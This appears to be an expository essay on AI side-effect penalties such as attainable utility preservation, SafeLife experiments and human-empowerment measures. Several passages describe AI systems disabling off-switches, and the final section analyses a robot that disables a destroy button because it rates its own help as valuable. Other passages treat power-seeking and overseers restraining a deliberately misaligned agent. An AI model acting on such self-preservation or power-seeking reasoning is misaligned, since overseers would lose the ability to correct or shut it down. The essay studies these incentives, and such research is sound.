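The penalty weight had a safe range. In Options, the agent began to cause side effects when the weight was small. When the weight was above 1, it never reached the goal in any grid. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total the agent could achieve on all its auxiliary goals by doing nothing. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal, and the scaled penalty for finishing is exactly 1. With a weight of 0.67, finishing is worth 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 points. With a weight of 1.2, it is worth −0.2, so the agent does better by not finishing. Designers could apparently start with a high weight and lower it until the agent became useful, as Turner had proposed in 2018.

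The result for the off-switch also depended on how far ahead the agent looked. In Correction, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. A version of AUP that compared only the immediate results of acting and waiting failed this test, because an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch at the next. If its only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step it stays on, disabling the switch at once seems to gain it just 1 point over waiting. The gain over being shut down is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 points at the discount factor of 0.996 that the researchers used. No choice of auxiliary goals would have fixed this version. The successful version had a perfect model of the grid and compared the results of acting and waiting if it then did nothing for the remaining steps.

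### One learned goal in SafeLife

Drawing a reward for every state is practical only when there are few states. The grids had dozens, while the game SafeLife has billions. Its cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and fragile green patterns often stand in the way. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there with a single auxiliary goal that a program had derived from images of the game. Their procedure had five steps:

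1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps and collects images of the game.
2. The researchers shrink the images, reduce them to levels of brightness, and use them to train an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each image and then tries to reconstruct it. In this case, it compresses the whole image into one number.
3. That number becomes the auxiliary reward.
4. Over the next million steps, a second network learns how much of this reward the agent could collect after each possible action.
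5. The agent trains on its real task for 3.9 million steps. At each step it pays a penalty for the difference between what it could collect after its chosen action and after doing nothing. The penalty weight rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody told the program that green cells mattered. The researchers scored side effects by how much the final arrangement of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern adds about 4.

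They compared this agent with three others that used the same learning algorithm. The first had no penalty. The second used AUP with a cruder auxiliary reward, a *random projection*, which is a randomly weighted sum of the pixel brightnesses in a shrunken image. The third was penalized for each cell that differed from its starting value. The table shows each agent's side effects as a share of those caused by the agent with no penalty.

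| Type of level | AUP, learned reward | AUP, random projection | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | Similar to another unpenalised learner | Also low, but less task reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About 100% | Well below AUP, but less task reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Slightly worse | Below AUP, but less task reward |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 52% | Usually earned no task reward |

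(For the last type of level, one sentence in the paper lists the random projection among the agents that did extremely poorly. The figure of 52 per cent and the paper's later discussion contradict it.)

On the task itself, AUP with the learned reward did better than the agent with no penalty in the easy building levels, about as well when removing red cells, and worse in the levels with additional green cells. In the levels with yellow cells, it earned 111 per cent of the unpenalised agent's reward. The researchers suspect that the penalty accidentally guided learning.

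The first two columns come close to a direct test of whether the description matters. Both use attainable utility with one auxiliary goal, which nobody chose with green cells in mind. The two goals differ in how a program turns an image into a number. In the easy building levels, the agent whose goal uses an autoencoder avoids most side effects, while the other does about as badly as a learner with no penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder gave the reward more structure.

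The choice of auxiliary reward may not be the only cause of the gap, though. The paper's settings list a penalty weight of only 0.001 for the random projection, against a maximum of 0.1 for the learned reward. A weaker penalty could explain some of the gap, although the weights are hard to compare because the two rewards may have different scales. The agent may also have been worse at estimating how much it could collect of one reward than of the other.

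Further runs in the easy building levels varied the learned reward. The autoencoder compressed each image into 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and the auxiliary goals were random weighted sums of those numbers. More detailed encodings usually led to more side effects, apparently because the agent found the resulting rewards harder to learn. Using four or eight goals also worked poorly, although adding goals had helped in the small grids, and the researchers could not explain why. But in these levels, even the worst version of AUP caused fewer side effects than no penalty did.

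A final weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. In these runs, the standard version of AUP earned 98 per cent of the unpenalised agent's reward and caused just over half of its side effects, up from 28 per cent of them in the main experiment. The levels were newly generated but of the same type, and the paper's appendix indicates that results depended on which levels the agent trained on. The main comparison tested agents only on the levels they had trained on, so we should treat its percentages as rough.

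Knowing what the autoencoder's number represents would help explain the result. An autoencoder keeps the information that best helps it reconstruct the image. In SafeLife, most of the visible detail consists of patterns that an agent can destroy, so a number that summarises the image may well change when the agent destroys them. In photographs of a real kitchen, the best single number might track whether the lights were on. The agent would then avoid changing the lighting but receive little penalty for breaking a vase.

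### Distance penalties in the same game

In SafeLife's static levels, where nothing moved by itself, the state-distance penalty kept side effects low and beat AUP in two of the three level types. The agent caused almost every change in these levels, so the number of changed cells closely tracked the damage to green cells. The scoring also favours this kind of penalty, because the side-effect score is itself a distance between states, restricted to the cells the designers had chosen to protect.

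The price was lower task reward. AUP allowed the agent to push a crate aside and bring it back later, while the distance penalty applied for as long as the crate was out of place. Turner and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain this. If the agent can certainly get from each of two states to the other within *k* steps, the most reward it can collect for any goal (with rewards between 0 and 1) differs between the two states by at most

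(1 − γ<sup>k</sup>) / (1 − γ)

With the discount factor of 0.97 used in SafeLife and *k* equal to 3, this is about 2.9 points out of a possible 33.

*SafeLife 1.0* reports an earlier experiment that found the same trade-off. It scores task performance and damage as shares of their maximum values. In static building levels, raising the penalty weight from 0 to 1 reduced damage to green patterns from 0.35 to 0.21 and task performance from 0.48 to 0.42. At a weight of 2, damage fell to 0.13 and performance to 0.27.

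The extra destruction in levels with random growth was large. When the agent had to remove red cells, a weight of 0.5 increased the disturbance of yellow patterns from 0.09, about the normal level when the agent leaves them alone, to 0.91. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 reduced its success rate from 64 to 6.7 per cent without reducing the damage to green patterns.

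The starting-state baseline may have caused these failures, as it did in Sushi, and AUP had the advantage of the stepwise inaction baseline in SafeLife. Neither SafeLife paper tested a distance penalty with the stepwise inaction baseline in the levels with yellow cells, which would show whether state distance also contributed.

### Tests since 2025

More recent penalties tend to use more information about what people want. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP for language-model agents. They replace the auxiliary goals with *overseers*, which can be smaller language models, simple rules or any other program that scores a proposed action. The penalty for action *a* in state *s* is

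Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |*q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*<sub>0</sub>)|

where *q*<sub>i</sub> is the score from overseer *i* and *a*<sub>0</sub> is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The form is that of AUP, but the scores needn't measure anyone's ability. If one overseer checks whether a change to some code goes beyond the request, the designers have already decided that this matters.

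They also adjust the penalty weight λ while the agent works:

λ<sub>t+1</sub> = λ<sub>t</sub> + η(ℓ<sub>t</sub> − α)

Here ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the harm observed after step *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average level of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.95 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one. Overman and Bayati report that weaker overseers restrained a deliberately misaligned stronger agent on a modified set of software tasks, and that the method reduced ethical violations in text-based games while preserving reward. The method is a practical way to set the weight, provided somebody can recognise harm after it happens. But the guarantee concerns average harm, so it offers little protection if a single harmful action could be irreversible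 and catastrophic.

Other recent methods also specify more directly what the agent should avoid. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the rate at which an action does harm compared with a reference action, which requires a definition of harm. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) stays closer to the earlier work. Its penalty uses estimated values in imagined situations and the stepwise inaction baseline, but is meant to punish only negative effects. *RLVP* (2026) penalises violations that a program can verify along the agent's path. Agents trained on this penalty without any reward for the outcome completed no tasks in any run, much as the SafeLife agent stopped moving when the penalty weight was too high.

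The 2020 SafeLife experiment compares measuring state distance with measuring ability more directly than any of these papers does, since they address other questions.

### What small worlds leave out

Random goals worked in the small grids partly because those grids had few states. By the same arithmetic as for the vase and the air, an act that puts half of a world's *n* states out of reach reduces what the agent can achieve by an average fraction of 1/(*n* + 2). With 40 states and a penalty weight of 0.67, the penalty is about 0.016. At a discount factor of 0.996, a two-step detour reduces the agent's reward by a fraction of only about 0.008, so the penalty is large enough to make the agent take the detour.

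With 2,000 states, the penalty for the same act is about 0.0003, and the agent takes the shortcut. The penalty becomes too small to make the detour worthwhile at about 80 states. Raising the penalty's weight to 1 extends this limit only to about 120 states, and above 1 the agent doesn't finish its task. These figures assume a simplified agent that places no value on reaching its auxiliary goals sooner, and designers could scale the penalty differently. Still, they show that a method can work with dozens of states but fail when the description includes a few more irrelevant details.

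In SafeLife, the researchers overcame this problem by basing the reward on an image compressed by an autoencoder. They considered a random reward for each of SafeLife's billions of states far too hard for an agent to learn. The autoencoder had to discard nearly all the detail, but the experiment still succeeded, which fits Krakovna's view that AUP works when its goals use a suitably coarse description.

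SafeLife contains some irrelevant change, since the yellow cells grow at random and recover if the agent disturbs them. AUP handled this, which is modest evidence in its favour. But an agent in SafeLife can cross open ground without disturbing anything. Lindner and colleagues distinguish environments that are highly sensitive to typical actions, such as moving, from those that are sensitive only to unusual ones, such as firing a weapon. A penalty can discourage unusual actions without making the agent useless, but it can't do the same for movement, which in a real room always disturbs the air.

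SafeLife also has far less irrelevant detail than the real world. A standard level has 676 cells (26 × 26), so even if every cell changed, the total change would be less than 200 times the size of a four-cell green pattern. A cubic metre of air contains about 10<sup>25</sup> molecules. SafeLife leaves out everything smaller than a cell by design, and whoever builds a robot for a real kitchen would have to find a way to leave out such detail too.

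Researchers could test the objection about air molecules in a small grid. They could add switches that affect nothing, draw random rewards over the enlarged set of states, and count the switches needed before the agent starts pushing the crate into the corner. To test the dependence on how the grid is described, they could recode it reversibly, as with the vase and the dusty shelves, and write one auxiliary goal for each new variable. They could also run a distance penalty with the stepwise inaction baseline in the same grids, to test both approaches with the same irrelevant details.

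## Whose ability should be measured?

Even if designers find auxiliary goals that ignore the air, AUP still measures what the AI can achieve, while Turner's theory is about what people can achieve.

The AI's ability is easier to calculate than ours. Measuring it instead relies on an assumption that Turner summarized in 2018 as "the agent's ability to achieve goals ≈ our ability to achieve goals".

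The approximation is most plausible for disasters. People and AIs use the same matter and energy, so an AI that turned the planet into paper clips would leave very little for its own auxiliary goals or for ours. But in smaller events, the AI's ability to achieve its goals can change a great deal while our ability to achieve ours stays the same, or the reverse.

### Where the two abilities come apart

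Suppose an AI on an isolated computer connects itself to the internet. If its chance of achieving each auxiliary goal rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the penalty is 0.7, although nobody has lost anything yet. Now suppose a warehouse robot, whose auxiliary goals are all about pallets, steps on a worker's glasses. She can't read or drive until she replaces them, but the robot can stack pallets as well as before, so its penalty is zero. If we judged by what people lost, the robot's act would be the worse of the two.

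Turner could defend the first result, since a sudden gain in power is what he most wants to prevent, and the harm might come later. But penalizing the connection makes the AI less useful. An AI that wants to look up a train time gets the same penalty for connecting as one that plans to rob a bank, because attainable utility depends on what an AI could do with the connection, whatever it intends.

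The second result is harder to defend. The robot would get some penalty if the worker might switch it off in anger, but that requires her to know what broke her glasses. Designers could add an auxiliary goal about glasses, but they would then be listing the things a robot might harm, which they had hoped to avoid.

### One flood, many impacts

Replacing the AI's ability with "ours" isn't straightforward either, as Turner's flooded forest shows. In his account, an event's impact on an agent depends on the agent's capabilities, goals, vantage point and knowledge. In his example, settlers choose a site near hills full of ore. If their tools can't extract the ore, it doesn't benefit them until later.

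This is a complete theory of why events matter, even though it doesn't add up their effects into a total. The flood is bad for deer and good for fish, and there doesn't have to be a further fact about how big its impact was overall, but a penalty has to be a single number.

Suppose the flood cuts a deer's chance of surviving the year from 0.9 to 0 and raises a fish's from 0 to 0.9. A robot that works equally well on land and under water sees no change in its own prospects. With one deer and one fish, different rules give different totals:

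| Rule | Impact of the flood |
|---|---|
| Change in the robot's own ability | 0 |
| Average change, with gains offsetting losses | 0 |
| Average loss, ignoring gains | 0.45 |
| Average change, counting gains and losses alike | 0.9 |
| Largest loss to any animal | 0.9 |

The average also depends on how many animals of each kind there are. With 100 deer and 10,000 fish, the average loss falls below 0.01, though every deer is as badly off as before. Designers could give each deer more weight, but they would have to decide how much.

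Naiff and Goel suggest combining different people's judgements by taking the largest impact on anyone. This protects a minority like the deer, but among eight billion people, almost any useful act changes a lot for somebody. For example, if an AI helps a company choose between two applicants, one of them doesn't get the job.

Designers must also decide what abilities and knowledge to assume. Attainable utility is the value of the best policy, and in the usual formalism a policy can depend on every detail of the state. Suppose a robot changes the combination of your safe and doesn't tell you. The best policy is to dial the new combination, so by this measure you can still open the safe. The measure would register the loss only if it included a model of what you know. Similarly, removing a ramp beside some stairs makes no difference to someone who can climb them, but it may keep a wheelchair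 user out of the building.

### Pedestrians, pigeons and cats

In a discussion with Krakovna and Turner, the researcher Koen Holtman questioned whether lost options can represent how people rank harms. Krakovna had argued that measures such as relative reachability and attainable utility can distinguish hitting a pedestrian from making a pigeon fly away, because hitting the pedestrian eliminates more options. Holtman then imagined a machine that must drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have very particular ideas about how these compare, and he doubted that anyone could reproduce those ideas by tuning a few constants in a formula for the options lost "by driving over X".

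His doubt seems justified no matter whose options we count. If we count the machine's, driving into a concrete post may be worse than hitting any of the animals, because the post would damage the machine more. If we count people's options, killing a stray cat barely reduces them, yet many people would object strongly. If we count cats' options, somebody has to decide how many of them equal one human option, which is a value judgment.

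Krakovna replied that measures probably need some *semantic structure*, meaning information about what things in the world are and how they matter, but that she would like to use as little of it as possible. She thought an agent might learn this structure without explicit human input, for example by observing how people have arranged their surroundings. Designers could then give more weight to states in which the cats or pigeons are alive.

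Holtman answered that such a measure would still contain a lot of semantic structure, acquired indirectly. A button marked "do not like" sends one bit, but whoever presses it draws on what they know about which effects matter. This is compatible with Krakovna's argument that designers might not have to write the information down themselves.

Turner conceded more in his reply. He separated two aims for an impact measure: stopping catastrophic power-seeking by very capable AIs, and discouraging ordinary side effects. He expected that a clean solution to the first would need no semantic structure. For side effects, he thought AUP could make a lot of progress without that structure, but a full solution would need it. Some effects depend on values, as with pigeons and cats, and others are too far away. He pointed out that a penalty on the AI's own ability won't register a vase that breaks on the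 other side of the planet.

If the aim is only to prevent catastrophe, the AI's ability only has to rise whenever the AI becomes able to overpower people, and doesn't have to track ours in general. Holtman questioned even this, arguing that power-seeking turns catastrophic when at least two power-seeking parties with different goals share an environment, so he wanted models with at least two players. Turner thought the simplest workable design would just keep the AI from gaining much power for itself, without representing anyone else's. Holtman replied that researchers may need the richer model even if the AI doesn't. In his work on agents that accept correction, he had to extend his model to define a safety property about control, although the agent's reward function didn't need the extension.

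One reason to side with Holtman is that if everyone else becomes weaker while an AI's abilities stay constant, the AI grows more powerful relative to them, but its penalty can be zero. According to Naiff and Goel, Stuart Armstrong has also argued that a penalty on the AI's own ability can stay low while its influence grows through other agents.

### Helping one person at a time

Some researchers have tried to measure human ability directly, usually so that an AI can aim to increase it instead of avoiding a penalty. Many of them apply empowerment, the older measure of control over the future, to a person rather than to the AI.

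*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language-model assistants. The assistant uses a language model's uncertainty to find where the user has a real decision to make. It does the obvious work up to that point and leaves the decision to the user, without trying to infer the user's preferences. For example, if a user is writing to a landlord, such an assistant might fill in the address and stop where the user has to choose between asking for repairs and giving notice.

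The method doesn't need a list of human goals, but it assumes that the user would have wanted whatever the model can predict anyway. That assumption will be wrong more often for people with unusual wishes. The method also depends on the model's description of the world, because the model's probabilities determine what counts as a decision.

An assistant that gives its user more power can leave someone else with less. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment disempowered a bystander. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned less. The user might well object to this sum because it gives both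 people's empowerment equal weight.

### A measure of everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that AUP and reachability take the agent's perspective instead of measuring human capability. Their measure starts with one person *h* and one goal *g*, which is a set of world states, such as all those in which the vase is intact. The person's capability *C*<sub>h</sub><sup>g</sup> is the probability that they will attain the goal, discounted for delay. The calculation uses a model of how people with that goal actually behave, so changing the combination of your safe reduces your capability.

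The next step adds up the person's capabilities over all possible goals:

*I*<sub>h</sub> = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> (*C*<sub>h</sub><sup>g</sup>)<sup>ζ</sup>

The parameter ζ is greater than 1, so unreliable options count for less. Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2. Someone who can choose among eight outcomes with certainty has log<sub>2</sub> 8, or 3 bits of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has a capability of 1/2 for each outcome. With ζ = 2, the squares of these capabilities add up to 1, so the person has log<sub>2</sub> 1, or 0 bits.

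The last step combines people:

*P* = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>h</sub> 2<sup>−ξ*I*<sub>h</sub></sup>

The larger ξ is, the more the total depends on whoever has the least power. The robot also considers *P* at later times and usually, but not always, chooses the action with the best long-term result. Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot to maximise the measure fully, because the measure almost certainly misses some important aspects of power.

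To use this method, the robot needs a model of how people would pursue each goal, but it doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants, so the method is nearly value-agnostic about individual goals. But because the sum treats all goals alike, *I*<sub>h</sub> doesn't change if a person loses one goal and gains another that is equally attainable. By this measure, someone who can no longer visit her daughter but can now visit a museum just as easily has as much power as before. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns what people want and weights their goals accordingly, but that requires the kind of value learning their basic method avoids.

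The value of ζ also affects how many options a robot will offer. For a person who sometimes chooses wrongly, Heitzig and Potham derive a number of about (e<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β equal to 3 and ζ equal to 2, the robot offers 19 options, and by the same model the person picks the one they want only 53 per cent of the time. Many people would prefer five options, from which they would pick the right one 83 per cent of the time, but the measure gives five options 1.8 bits and 19 options 2.4.

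### The choice of description returns

For one person, the logarithm keeps irrelevant detail from distorting the measured loss. Suppose an owner can keep her vase or break it. She has 1 bit while the vase is intact and 0 bits once it is broken. If the description also includes 1,000 arrangements of the air, and she can bring about any of them, she has about 11 bits before the vase breaks and about 10 afterwards. She still loses exactly 1 bit, whereas the same extra detail made the loss almost vanish under AUP with random goals.

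But even when we measure the owner's ability instead of the robot's, the choice of goals can change the result. Suppose the owner of the room with a vase and ten clean shelves can break the vase but can't mend it or change the dust. The designers write two goals for each variable, one for each value. If they describe the dust with the ordinary variables, she can attain 12 of the 22 goals before the vase breaks and 11 afterwards, a loss of about 0.13 bits. If they use the artificial variables, which all change when the vase breaks, she can attain all 22 before and 11 afterwards, a loss of 1 bit.

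If each goal is a single complete state, the loss is 1 bit under both descriptions. But Heitzig and Potham advise against such goals in their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), partly because these goals wouldn't work well when somebody refines the world model.

This could go wrong, for example, when the robot compares losses to different people. Suppose ξ is 1, and Anna and Ben each have goals about the exact state of their own house. Each can choose between two states, so each adds 1/2 to the sum in *P*. Now the designers add 1,000 possible arrangements of the books on Anna's shelves to the description of her house. She appears to have 2,000 options, so her term falls to 1/2,000. If each of them then loses half of their options, Ben's loss raises the sum by 1/2 and Anna's by only 1/2,000. The robot will treat Ben's loss as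 a thousand times worse because the designers described Anna's house in more detail.

### Weights and membership

ξ determines which sacrifices the robot may impose. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham set it to 1, so that no gain to one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two things. But gains to two others can. When everyone chooses among sure outcomes, each person contributes one divided by their number of options. Three people with two options each add up to 1.5. If one is left with a single option and the others get five each, the sum falls to 1.4, which counts as an improvement. To rule out every such trade in a world of eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33, and the robot would then care about almost nobody except those with the least power.

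Designers also have to decide whom to include in the sum. Heitzig and Potham expect problems about who counts as human and about population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Their formula uses a fixed list of people, so someone who dies stays on the list with very little power. If designers removed people when they died, each death would remove a term from the sum and *P* would rise. Adding a newborn would always lower *P*. The deer and the fish aren't on the list, so flooding a forest matters only through its effects on people.

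### What a robot does with such a measure

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 version in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The robot didn't know the goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The possible goals were the open cells of the grid, so the designers had already chosen a description in which only the person's position mattered.

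The formula contains no term for the robot's own power. Connecting to the internet, which AUP penalises heavily, would therefore count as an improvement if the robot expected to use the connection to help people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot might gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. They think it is debatable whether this is a problem if people don't lose power. A robot that wrongly expects its later actions to be helpful would see no reason for caution. They warn that errors in the world model or the set of goals could lead to "wishful thinking".

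The difference is clearest with an off-switch, which AUP discourages an agent from disabling. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with one button that pauses it and another that destroys it. For most settings of their model, the robot disables the destroy button, since people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. It leaves the pause button working unless people are too likely to press one of the buttons or its help is too valuable. The robot's incentive to stop people from switching it off therefore grows with its estimate of its own usefulness.
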